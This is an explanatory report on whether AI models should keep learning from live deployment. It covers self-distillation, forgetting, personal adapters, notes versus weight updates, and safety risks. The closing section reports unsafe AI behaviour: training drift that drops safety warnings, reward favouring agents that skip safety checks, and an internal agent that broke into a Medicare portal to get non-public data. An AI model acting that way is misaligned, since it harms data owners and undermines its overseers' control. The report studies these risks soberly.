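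With this method, Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, went from 21.3 to 41.2 points on new research tasks and from 40.2 to 46.8 on new office tasks. Reinforcement learning on the live attempts alone reached 37.0 and 44.5. The gap was larger during deployment. Over the whole stream of office tasks, the agent that practised scored 4.5 points above a frozen agent, while the one that learned only from live attempts scored slightly below the frozen agent. The method also did best with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B.

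The practice helps only if the model can recognise its better attempts. Let $C_K$ be the average gap between the best of $K$ attempts and the best possible score, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the model's own scoring, leaving aside any error that affects all the attempts equally. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing among $K$ attempts beats making a single one whenever

$$C_1 - C_K > 2\epsilon.$$

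The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the model underrates the best attempt and overrates a weaker one by the same amount. If the best of seven attempts is typically 0.15 better than a single attempt, the scoring errors have to stay below 0.075. Overrating every attempt by the same amount does no harm, because only the differences between scores matter.

But the seven extra attempts are simulated. A developer can copy a folder of spreadsheets but not the client who received the report, and can't take back an email. DEAL is a good way to get more out of a single response when the work happens mostly on a computer, but it would do little for a job like running the bicycle shop.

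### How close the experiments came to live use

| Work | Main model | Source of the feedback | Attempts at each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Error messages and tests | Several |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Expert answers | One per training step |
| Dong and colleagues (games) | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | Two text games | One reply per saved point |
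| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Real users of ChatGPT | One rewrite, or 64 answers |
| Dong and colleagues (code) | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Real programmers' final code | One, finished by the user |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Simulated users | One |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Simulated users | One live, seven in copies |

None of these experiments had an agent do long jobs for real people and learn from their written feedback. Only Echo trained a model on its own users' reactions, and its tasks were a few lines of code at most. Simulated users make learning easier because they respond every time and want the same thing in each session. Tan and colleagues call their feedback an idealised simplification.

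*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that self-distillation has reached a commercial product through simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint where the model could have done better, such as just before a bad tool call, and using the model with the hint as the teacher. The technique therefore seems ready for serious use, but it is much less certain that real users' remarks are good enough to serve as the hints.

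### When the model misreads the feedback

Patel says that self-distillation needs no outside reward, only a model that can learn the right things in context. That condition is demanding because the model's own interpretation of the feedback sets the training target, so if the interpretation is wrong, the model will be trained to repeat the mistake.

Feedback can lead to a bad update even when it is interpreted correctly. The user who wrote "Don't include n" had asked for all numbers from 1 to n, and most people who make that request want n included. The student model receives only the request, so the update trains it to leave out n for everyone. The correction belonged in that user's context, and a developer would need a way to distinguish it from corrections that apply to all users.

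Errors can also grow from one round to the next, because the teacher and the student share their weights. Suppose users often ask for shorter answers, and the model wrongly responds by dropping its safety warnings. It normally drops them in 10 per cent of answers, and a request for brevity triples the odds. If the developer keeps the original model as the teacher, the student's rate can rise to 25 per cent at most. If each new version becomes the next teacher and makes the same error, the rate reaches 75 per cent after three rounds and 96 per cent after five.

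Training can break down in a similar way even when the feedback is accurate. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely along with the student, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never got above 36.1 per cent. It reached 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher and 50.6 per cent with one that could change only a little. A frozen teacher can't benefit from what the student has learned.

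Student models pick up smaller quirks from their teachers in the same way. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, students sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teachers had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training fixed this, but only because someone had noticed the phrase and it always came at the start.

Wang and colleagues found that a hint can greatly change the probability of some tokens, so they cap the effect on any one token. With a cap of 1, the bracket in the Python example would score 1 instead of 2.1. They also generate several hints and choose the one that keeps the teacher's predictions closest to the student's. With hints picked at random, a larger model needed 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 it needed with scores alone. These measures prevent sudden damage but don't correct a small push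 in the wrong direction that recurs in every round. Choosing hints that fit the student's existing predictions might even preserve a mistake it already makes.

An independent check is more useful. Tan and colleagues' agent still did better than the untrained model when up to 80 per cent of the feedback was misleading, partly because its marking scheme also drew on the task and the files it had produced. But the test lasted only 20 training steps, and the experimenters supplied the misleading comments. The paper's proof also assumes that scoring errors are small apart from an error shared by all the attempts, which is not true if the judge systematically gives higher scores to answers without warnings.

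More users would help with random misreadings, which tend to cancel out when the model trains on thousands of messages, but not with the missing warnings, because every copy of the model would misread the request the same way.

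## Forgetting, and the choice between one shared model and many personal ones

Even an accurate lesson from a user can make a model worse at other tasks, because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. An update that improves performance on one task also changes weights that others depend on.

In a simple example from *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 million weights to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort digits, and add while keeping only the last three digits of the sum, in that order. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The training on reversal included no addition problems, so nothing penalised updates that ruined addition.

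A simple technique called replay eliminated the forgetting in this case. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed those examples into the training data.

### Why a model's own attempts do less damage

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised training on written answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can in simulation. They tried dozens of settings so they could compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, while supervised training could not reach the same skill without lowering them considerably.

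Their explanation is that a new task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one way 40 per cent of the time and in a second way 10 per cent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Rewarding correct answers ideally removes the wrong ones and keeps the two correct ones in the same proportion, at 80 and 20 per cent. If an expert's written answers always use the second way, supervised training on them pushes it to 100 per cent. Both methods produce a model that is always right, but the KL divergence from the old model is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised training.

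The divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71 per cent in the language models. The researchers also trained a model on supervised answers constructed to be as close as possible to the old model's behaviour, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the protection comes from training on data close to the old model's behaviour, as reinforcement learning does.

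*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, and adds that it need not be perfectly fresh. Answers that the model regenerated at the start of each pass through the training questions could be enough, whereas answers generated once by the original model led to severe forgetting. This suggests that a company that collects new data every few hours, as Cursor does, is less exposed to forgetting than one that trains on last year's logs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

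### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning still does some damage, and it adds up. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests looked mild because they used old datasets, which the models might have met in pretraining. They assembled five recent tasks involving images (medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts) and trained models on them one after another. These are the average scores, in per cent, for a model with 4 billion weights:

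| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Unrelated tests (59.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO, the paper's own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Over five tasks, GRPO lost 11 points and supervised training lost 22, which fits *RL's Razor*. Even the smaller loss is hardly acceptable in a product that is supposed to learn every day.

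CPO limits how far certain weights may move. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting a random set of the same size barely helped, so the marked weights do seem to hold much of what the model learned. Many algorithms already have a brake of another kind, a penalty on divergence from the old model, but they measure it on the new task. Luo and colleagues show that forgetting depends on how far behaviour drifts on the *old* tasks, and the two can differ a lot when the tasks are unalike. In their tests the usual penalty made models learn less without reliably making them remember more. (A low forgetting score can mislead for the same reason. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out, the final result also depends on how well the model learned each task in the first place.)

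A model can also forget when its set of tasks stays the same. Under GRPO, a problem provides no training signal when every attempt succeeds, so problems the model has mastered stop contributing to training. Updates from other problems can then weaken the skill until the model starts failing again. If every attempt fails, the problem again provides no signal, and the model may never recover the skill.

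Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and training two fresh copies of the starting model on them, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. On programming problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights ended at 53.2 per cent with the original order and 57.0 per cent with the shuffled one. The copy trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual problems but finished an average of 12.4 points below them, while the shuffled copy finished 4.3 points below its own peaks.

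A company learning from live use can't shuffle its data, because it doesn't have tomorrow's data yet, but it can replay old successes alongside new ones. When Shen and colleagues tried this on the ordered data, it reduced forgetting in all six settings but raised final accuracy in only three. When they added replay to actual reinforcement learning, accuracy was as good or better, and the models could solve a wider range of problems when given many tries.

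### Replay, small steps and spare room

Replay looks like the most dependable remedy, and it doesn't always require a company to keep its old data. Marek and colleagues prompted a small Llama chatbot with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical trial report. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on that text. This prevented nearly all the forgetting. Ordinary training on a substitute dataset from another developer made the forgetting worse, presumably because the model then had two new things to learn. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay with both original and self-generated data to adapt a much larger open model, Nemotron 3 Super.

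Smaller updates also reduce forgetting, but halving their size roughly doubles the number needed. Replay let Marek and colleagues make large updates without the forgetting they usually cause.

No remedy helps a network that has no spare capacity. The same researchers trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, and it couldn't improve its Spanish without losing English, whereas one trained on 20 tokens per weight could. This is a problem for developers, who often train small models on enormous amounts of text to make them cheap to run. Those models may be the worst candidates for further learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also links longer pretraining to more forgetting.

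*CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgets, so we can't assume that the largest models have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem. The experiments on sequences of tasks didn't test this either, because they used models with at most 8 billion weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and Bethge, 2025) found mostly low to moderate forgetting when developers turned pretrained networks into finished models. That is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one round of training, and learning from deployment would involve hundreds.

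### Networks that stop learning

After many rounds, a network may also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks hadn't got harder.

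The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with PPO. Even on a floor that never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant, meaning they almost never activated.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but slowly replaces useless units. It scores each unit by how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are. Occasionally, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt from replacement for a while. In one network, replacing about one unit of the last layer every 200 updates was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity entirely. Simply penalising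 large weights also worked well on the image tasks.

This study did not test any large language models, because its experiments needed thousands of times as much computation as a single training run. According to the study, the problem may also not appear over a small number of tasks, so it is unclear when it would affect a deployed chatbot.

In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton went further and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would combine continual backpropagation, which supplies fresh units for new ideas, with the separate learning speeds in Oak Lab's design, which would keep most weights almost still when a new example arrives. The *Nature* paper is evidence only that continual backpropagation preserves plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and not that it prevents forgetting. In one of its main experiments, the network kept training on all the old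 pictures so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. Sutton may be right, but Oak Lab still has to do the research needed to test his claim.

Google has tried a related idea in Nested Learning, where some layers change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the news site Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less" (*Teaching AI to learn*).

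### One model for everyone

Javed explains in the Sequoia Capital interview that updating a whole model on one example badly damages its earlier knowledge. He says Cursor gets some protection from this forgetting by averaging over a large batch from many users, but he objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific then has to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

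A shared model loses less when the context shows what the user wants. For example, it can learn to copy whatever indentation it finds in a file, which suits everyone. It can't adapt this way to a rule that appears nowhere in the context, such as one laboratory's way of recognising a stained cell. If two laboratories have opposite rules, a model trained on both won't learn either one.

Pooling also creates a privacy problem. If a company trains on one customer's unpublished price list, another customer might extract it with the right question, and access controls on the original file can't protect the prices once they are in the weights. The Llama experiment showed that a model can produce text like its training data with almost no prompting, though it didn't test for private information. It is not yet known how often a model would leak facts learned from live use after updates on millions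 of sessions. A developer can reduce the risk by removing names and figures, or by training only on verdicts, but those measures remove much of what made the sessions informative.

### Separate weights for each customer

A personal copy of the model keeps one customer's confidential information from reaching others and can learn that customer's own rules. But it trains on far less data, which makes each update noisier. In OpenClaw-RL, the agent learned more slowly when each simulated user had a separate model.

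Then there is the cost of running it. Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a large sparse model runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 sequences at once, and that one user served alone could cost over 100 times more. (A sparse model uses only some of its weights for each token.)

The estimate comes from an argument that Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, set out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. To write one more token for everybody in a batch, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory and then do the arithmetic for each user. They fetch the weights once, however many users share them. The chips are fully busy when the arithmetic takes at least as long as the fetching:

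$$\frac{B \cdot N_{\text{active}}}{\text{arithmetic speed}} \ge \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{\text{memory speed}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge \frac{\text{arithmetic speed}}{\text{memory speed}} \cdot \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}} \approx 300 \times 8 = 2{,}400.$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences, and the $N$s are the total number of weights and the number active for one token. The first ratio, in matching units, is about 300 on most of today's chips. Pope used 8 for the second ratio, based on the share of DeepSeek V3's components that he said are active at a time. But he also said that 37 billion of its 700 billion weights are active, which would give about 5,700 sequences, so 2,400 is a low estimate.

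A lone user needs only the active weights for each token, so by the same reasoning the chips spend about 300 times as long fetching as calculating. The real penalty is lower because the chips also read each user's KV cache, which takes the same time per user in a batch of any size. That makes "over 100" a reasonable guess. A firm whose staff and agents run 500 sequences at once would pay roughly five times the efficient price for its own copy, and a very large firm might pay no extra. Full personal copies therefore favour big organisations, as Patel says.

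But Patel says this holds only if the lessons require changes to all the weights. If they fit into a small add-on such as LoRA, most of the penalty disappears. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how servers put customers with different add-ons into one batch. The servers run the shared weights once for everybody, calculate each customer's correction separately, and add it to the result. *Scute* (2026) served 1,024 customers from a single graphics card, using especially compact add-ons of a few megabytes.

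Serving many different add-ons still slows things down, but by nowhere near a factor of 100. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that standard serving software handles fewer requests as the number of different add-ons grows. With 128 of them, a better method handled 2.6 to 3 times as many requests as the standard software. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that mixing add-ons of different sizes also reduces performance, and that smarter placement could cut the number of processors needed by up to half.

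Whether an add-on has enough capacity depends on what it has to learn. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment, a very small add-on could learn from the rewards, so one should also be able to learn from a customer's accept-or-reject verdicts. The lab also found that placement matters, since add-ons attached only to the attention layers did worse even with the same number of weights. Large bodies of text are harder for an add-on to learn. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical web pages, LoRA learned less than full training and also forgot more, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that a model won't forget. A developer can at least restore the old model by switching the add-on off.

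### Merging personal versions

Ideally, each customer's copy would learn separately and the developer would then combine what the copies learned. Patel concedes that this may be harder than updating the weights for one user, but expects researchers to solve it "in due time".

The obvious method is to average the weights, but this can go wrong even in a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. If one customer's version has the weights 4 and 1, and another's has 1 and 4, both multiply the input by 4. Their average has the weights 2.5 and 2.5, so it multiplies the input by 6.25. Averaging works much better when the versions have stayed close to a common starting point. If both started at 2 and 2, and one moved to 2.1 and 2 while the other moved to 2 and 2.1, each would multiply the input by 4.2, and their average would multiply it by 4.2025.

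Averaging 1,000 versions of a model also shrinks a change found in only one customer's copy to a thousandth of its size, and such rare lessons are much of the reason to learn from live use. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting, although they combined versions from different stages of a model's training rather than from different users.

Products and robot fleets that already learn from many sources at once avoid the problem by pooling the data and training one set of weights. Pooling doesn't work for customers who chose a personal copy to keep their data private.

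## Whether notes and long context make weight updates unnecessary

A company can avoid forgetting, merging and the price of separate copies by freezing the model's weights and giving it better notes. If that works well enough, Patel's argument fails at its sixth premise, however much there is to learn from live use.

### How a frozen model improves

The simplest way to improve a frozen model's work is to show it the full record of its earlier sessions. When the record gets too long, software can store old cases and retrieve the few that resemble the current request, or the model can condense them into notes. Developers can also let an agent edit its own standing instructions or build a library of reusable skills, such as a tested script for filing expense claims.

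In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the agent looks up a skill in such a library, uses it, and revises it based on the result. If an expense claim comes back because the receipt was missing, the agent adds a step that checks for receipts. The paper calls this "deployment-time learning", although the weights stay fixed.

Notes can help a weak model only to a limited extent. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), rules written by people with inside knowledge of a set of text games raised the success rate of two small models from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent.

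### Lessons from a simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether ordinary feedback is enough for a frozen agent to learn from. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. Their agent handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, where it had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. Another language model played the customer, and a program checked whether the bank's records were correct at the end.

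The agent attempted every task four times, with the other tasks in between. After each attempt it could save one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment it was told only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

Over all four attempts, the open model Mistral Large solved 6.4 per cent of tasks without memory, 10.3 per cent when it learned from verdicts, and 17.0 per cent when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections. (The researchers didn't try it with verdicts alone.)

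An obvious objection is that the agent had already seen the answer when it met the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that the rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large solved 28.9 per cent of tasks with Sonnet's notes, far more than with its own. The notes evidently contained knowledge about the bank that another model could use.

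But the agent's first attempts give little sign that it got better at banking in general. By the later tasks, it had notes on most of the others, yet its first attempts succeeded about as often as those of an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the tasks have little in common. The experiment is good evidence that notes can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, which is very useful in a bank where the same requests keep coming back.

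### Full records and summaries

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that do have something in common. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure table names and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Once the agent has worked this out, it should need fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes out of date.

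To separate learning from general ability, they compared each agent with a copy that started afresh on every problem:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with experience}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

If the fresh copy scores 0.2, the experienced one scores 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25 per cent. These are the average results across six fields for two of the models:

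| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a run (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Retrieved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and the playbook, but retrieval matched it on gain. The test also favoured full histories because its sequences were short, with at most a few dozen problems in most fields and 90 in one, whereas a year of office work wouldn't fit in the context.

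The best agent achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. Agents often stuck to mistaken early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. A better method could achieve much more, but the benchmark didn't include any that changes weights, so it can't show that weight updates would do better.

Summaries can do harm because the model has to decide what an experience means before it has enough evidence. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play newly invented text games with hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, an agent using Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A raw record of the failure would not have ruled those combinations out. Raw records did best with the model Kimi K3, but with Opus 5, a method that rewrites the agent's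 instructions scored higher than raw records.

Better note-taking might fix some of this. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that writing good notes is hard because a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. It proposes giving a model's notes to a new copy working on other tasks, and training the model by rewarding notes that help. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) offers some support. An untrained model that managed another agent's memory slightly lowered that agent's score. After training, it raised the agent's success rate on a separate set of programming tasks from 37.6 to 41.1 per cent.

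### The saxophone students

Patel doubts that better notes could replace weight updates. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next reads her notes, has one try and adds to them. Patel says no student will play well on the first try, however long this continues, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain.

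He is surely right about saxophones, because playing one depends on small adjustments of breath, lips and fingers that a beginner can't make just from reading about them. Some of what AI systems have to learn is similar, such as the movements of the robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable.

Much of what a new employee learns is easier to write down. A note that one supplier always delivers late, or that prices are in cents, is useful to anyone who reads it. Judgement is harder to write down. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* mentions decisions that an experienced employee can make but never fully explain in a prompt. The biologist who tells a macrophage from a similar-looking dot may be making such a decision. The saxophone students can pass on only words, but a model's context can also hold examples, and a model might do well with 200 labelled pictures of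 dots.

Patel's students are also complete beginners, while a released model already has broad skills. The model is often more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and needs to know which songs the band plays and in what key. Written notes are a very good way to provide that kind of information.

The invented games are a fairer test, because their rules are new even to a capable model. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5, with frozen weights and a place to keep files, scored 23 points more in its last few rounds than in its first few. Kimi K3, without memory between rounds, improved by 0.3 points. The best human player had a higher peak score than Opus 5.5, 84.3 against 80.1, but a lower average, 53.5 against 61.0. Li and colleagues chose that player by peak score, so the comparison of peaks favours the human.

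A frozen model can therefore learn unfamiliar rules about as well as a good human player, at least over five or ten rounds of a game whose rules can be put into words. But it can learn the rules and still use them badly. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

### The frozen novice

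Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make an argument like Patel's mathematically in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They describe an agent that only takes notes as a frozen novice that starts every session with the same underlying ability.

Suppose a job involves $k$ concepts and each task combines two of them, so there are $N = k(k-1)/2$ kinds of task. An agent has notes on $n$ of these and gets them right. On the others, it succeeds at most a share $\bar\alpha$ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

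$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha.$$

One hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.5, the agent needs notes on 3,960 of them to reach 90 per cent. A model trained on the pairs might need far fewer examples, if the rule behind them is fairly simple and the training finds it.

The result depends almost entirely on $\bar\alpha$, which measures how well a frozen model handles cases that its notes don't cover. If the agent can work out the rule from its notes and gets 90 per cent of the new combinations right, the theorem no longer gives weight updates any advantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they have no matched experiment with a leading model. The theorem shows that $\bar\alpha$ is the quantity to measure, but it doesn't settle the argument.

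*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and long context will be good enough for most practical purposes. Its example is a model with a context window of a million tokens, half of which is reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a new model that can compress the notes may have come out. The numbers are made up, but the estimate is fairly cautious, because the model can keep most details in files and only note where they are. If that reduced the notes to 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days.

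The essay says that notes give the model information but don't make it more intelligent, and it relies on the next release for that improvement. This is a real concession to Patel, who wants a model that remembers its clients and also gets better at law by practising it.

Current agents are far from dependable at long jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested frozen models with saved memories and skills on 120 professional tasks, each with five stages that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the stages and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. But a single error on the checklist fails a stage, and the attempt ends if the one allowed retry also fails, so these figures reflect difficulty and strict marking as well as poor learning.

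### Notes and weight updates on the same tasks

Few experiments compare the two methods directly. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model with 9 billion weights recalled facts about simulated users, each with more than 100 chat sessions. They used self-distillation to train a small add-on for each user, so the model could answer without notes in its context. It answered 59.9 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 51.9 per cent when it had extracted notes in its context and 47.8 per cent when it used retrieval. Ordinary supervised training on the same data reached only 36.9 per cent, so the result depended heavily on the training method.

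When Fang and colleagues asked the same questions 80 sessions later, the add-on had lost its advantage, scoring 32.4 per cent against 40.1 for retrieval. It also led the model to invent facts about users, such as their salaries. A combined system did best on the original questions, with 66.1 per cent. It answered from the weights first, checked the answer against the stored notes, and answered again from the notes if they didn't support it.

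In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. A method that rewrites the prompt improved quickly at finance but lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. Self-distillation, which updates the weights, ended at or above the starting level on all three. A better note-taking system might have kept the finance notes in a separate file, so the loss is partly a failure of this particular prompt-rewriting method.

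The same study has a possible example of weight updates succeeding where notes fail. The task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. After training on successive years, self-distillation reached about 62 per cent accuracy on later years, while the methods that edit prompts got worse. This is weak evidence, because self-distillation's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent on the years already used for training. Fewer later years also remained to test as training went on, so the rise may partly reflect which years were left.

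Notes and weight updates both helped on chains of actions in an email program. A playbook raised a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent on three-step chains. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B from 0 to 40 per cent.

### Cost and correcting mistakes

| | Notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a lesson | A few lines of text | A training run and new tests |
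| Using it | More text to process each time | Almost no extra cost |
| Inspecting it | A person can read it | A person has to infer it from the model's behaviour |
| Removing it | Delete the note | Restore an earlier version or switch off an add-on |
| Moving to another model | Copy the file | Train again |

Weight updates take more computing up front but less for each later question. Fang and colleagues estimate that the add-on would need to answer about 600 questions to save as much text processing as its preparation required, compared with rereading the user's full history each time. Compared with retrieval, it would need to answer around 100,000. The estimate leaves out the computing used for training itself, so the true figures are higher. Few individual users would ask that many questions, but a company's standard procedures might come up that often.

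Notes are much easier to correct than weight updates, because switching off an add-on that holds the updated weights removes the good lessons along with the bad one. Deleting a note may still not remove a mistake, because the model may have copied it into a summary or based another rule on it. Gradient Flow expects notes and edited instructions to spread first because they are easier to correct, and weight updates to start in busy, valuable services with clear feedback.

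Notes also make it easier to change suppliers. Patel expects that switching away from a model with personalized weights would be like firing an employee who has spent months learning about the company. A company that keeps its lessons as text can give them to another supplier's model, as happened in the bank experiment with Mistral Large and Sonnet.

### What would settle the question

Xu and colleagues propose a good test in which an agent would work in one field for many sessions, encounter concepts only separately, and then face tasks that combine them. The test would compare retrieval, written rules, weight updates and a mixture of these, giving each the same starting model, experience and amount of compute.

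The test would strongly support Patel's premise if the agents with notes stopped improving on new combinations while the agents with weight updates kept getting better. If a frozen model kept up throughout, weight updates would be unnecessary in that field, except perhaps to save money. The test would have to use a leading model, because results from small models may overstate the benefit of changing weights. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the add-on's lead over the best text method fell from 8 points with the 9-billion-weight model to 1.2 points with a model three times as large.

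## The dangers of a model that learns while in use

Even if weight updates can teach a model things that notes can't, its developer still has to keep it from learning the wrong things. A model that trains while in use could harm people as it tries things out, gradually lose its safety training, or learn bad behaviour from users who teach it on purpose. Its safety tests would also have been run on an earlier version of the model. The case for learning from deployment assumes that developers can manage these risks.

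### Trial and error on real people

An agent can't find anything better by only repeating what already works, so it has to try actions whose results it can't predict. A bad attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, but in live use it may harm somebody else. Researchers call the problem of trying new things without causing serious harm "safe exploration."

Yahoo's news page could explore safely because showing an unpopular article would at worst bore a few readers. Safe exploration is much harder for an agent, which might try a new way to free up disk space and delete the only copy of a customer's accounts.

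*TAP* (2026) describes how training on average reward can make such accidents more likely. Its agents could act on a request at once or first check whether it was safe. Acting at once did harm in around 10 per cent of attempts, and checking almost always prevented it. But acting at once took fewer steps and earned more reward on average in all three benchmarks, so the training favoured agents that didn't check.

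Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job at once and 8 for checking first. If acting at once goes wrong one time in ten and then scores −5, its average reward is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 8.5,$$

which still beats 8. Checking pays only if an accident scores below −10. A developer can make the penalty that large, but only for accidents that somebody has thought of and that the system can detect. A customer who discovers the missing accounts at the end of the tax year gives no feedback on the day.

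Designers of ranking systems, which put search results or products in order, have worked on a more cautious method. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) aims to guarantee that a new ranking rule is at least as good as the one already in use. Designers judge the new rule by a pessimistic estimate of its performance. If old clicks suggest that it would raise the click rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent, but the estimate could be 0.8 points too high, they keep the old rule. With more data the possible error might shrink to 0.3 points, and they could then switch to the new one. This protects users on average, but a rule that improves the average can still seriously harm one person. The method also needs records of similar actions, which don't exist for something an agent has never tried.

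In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, but the breach led to a government taskforce and a review by several agencies, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

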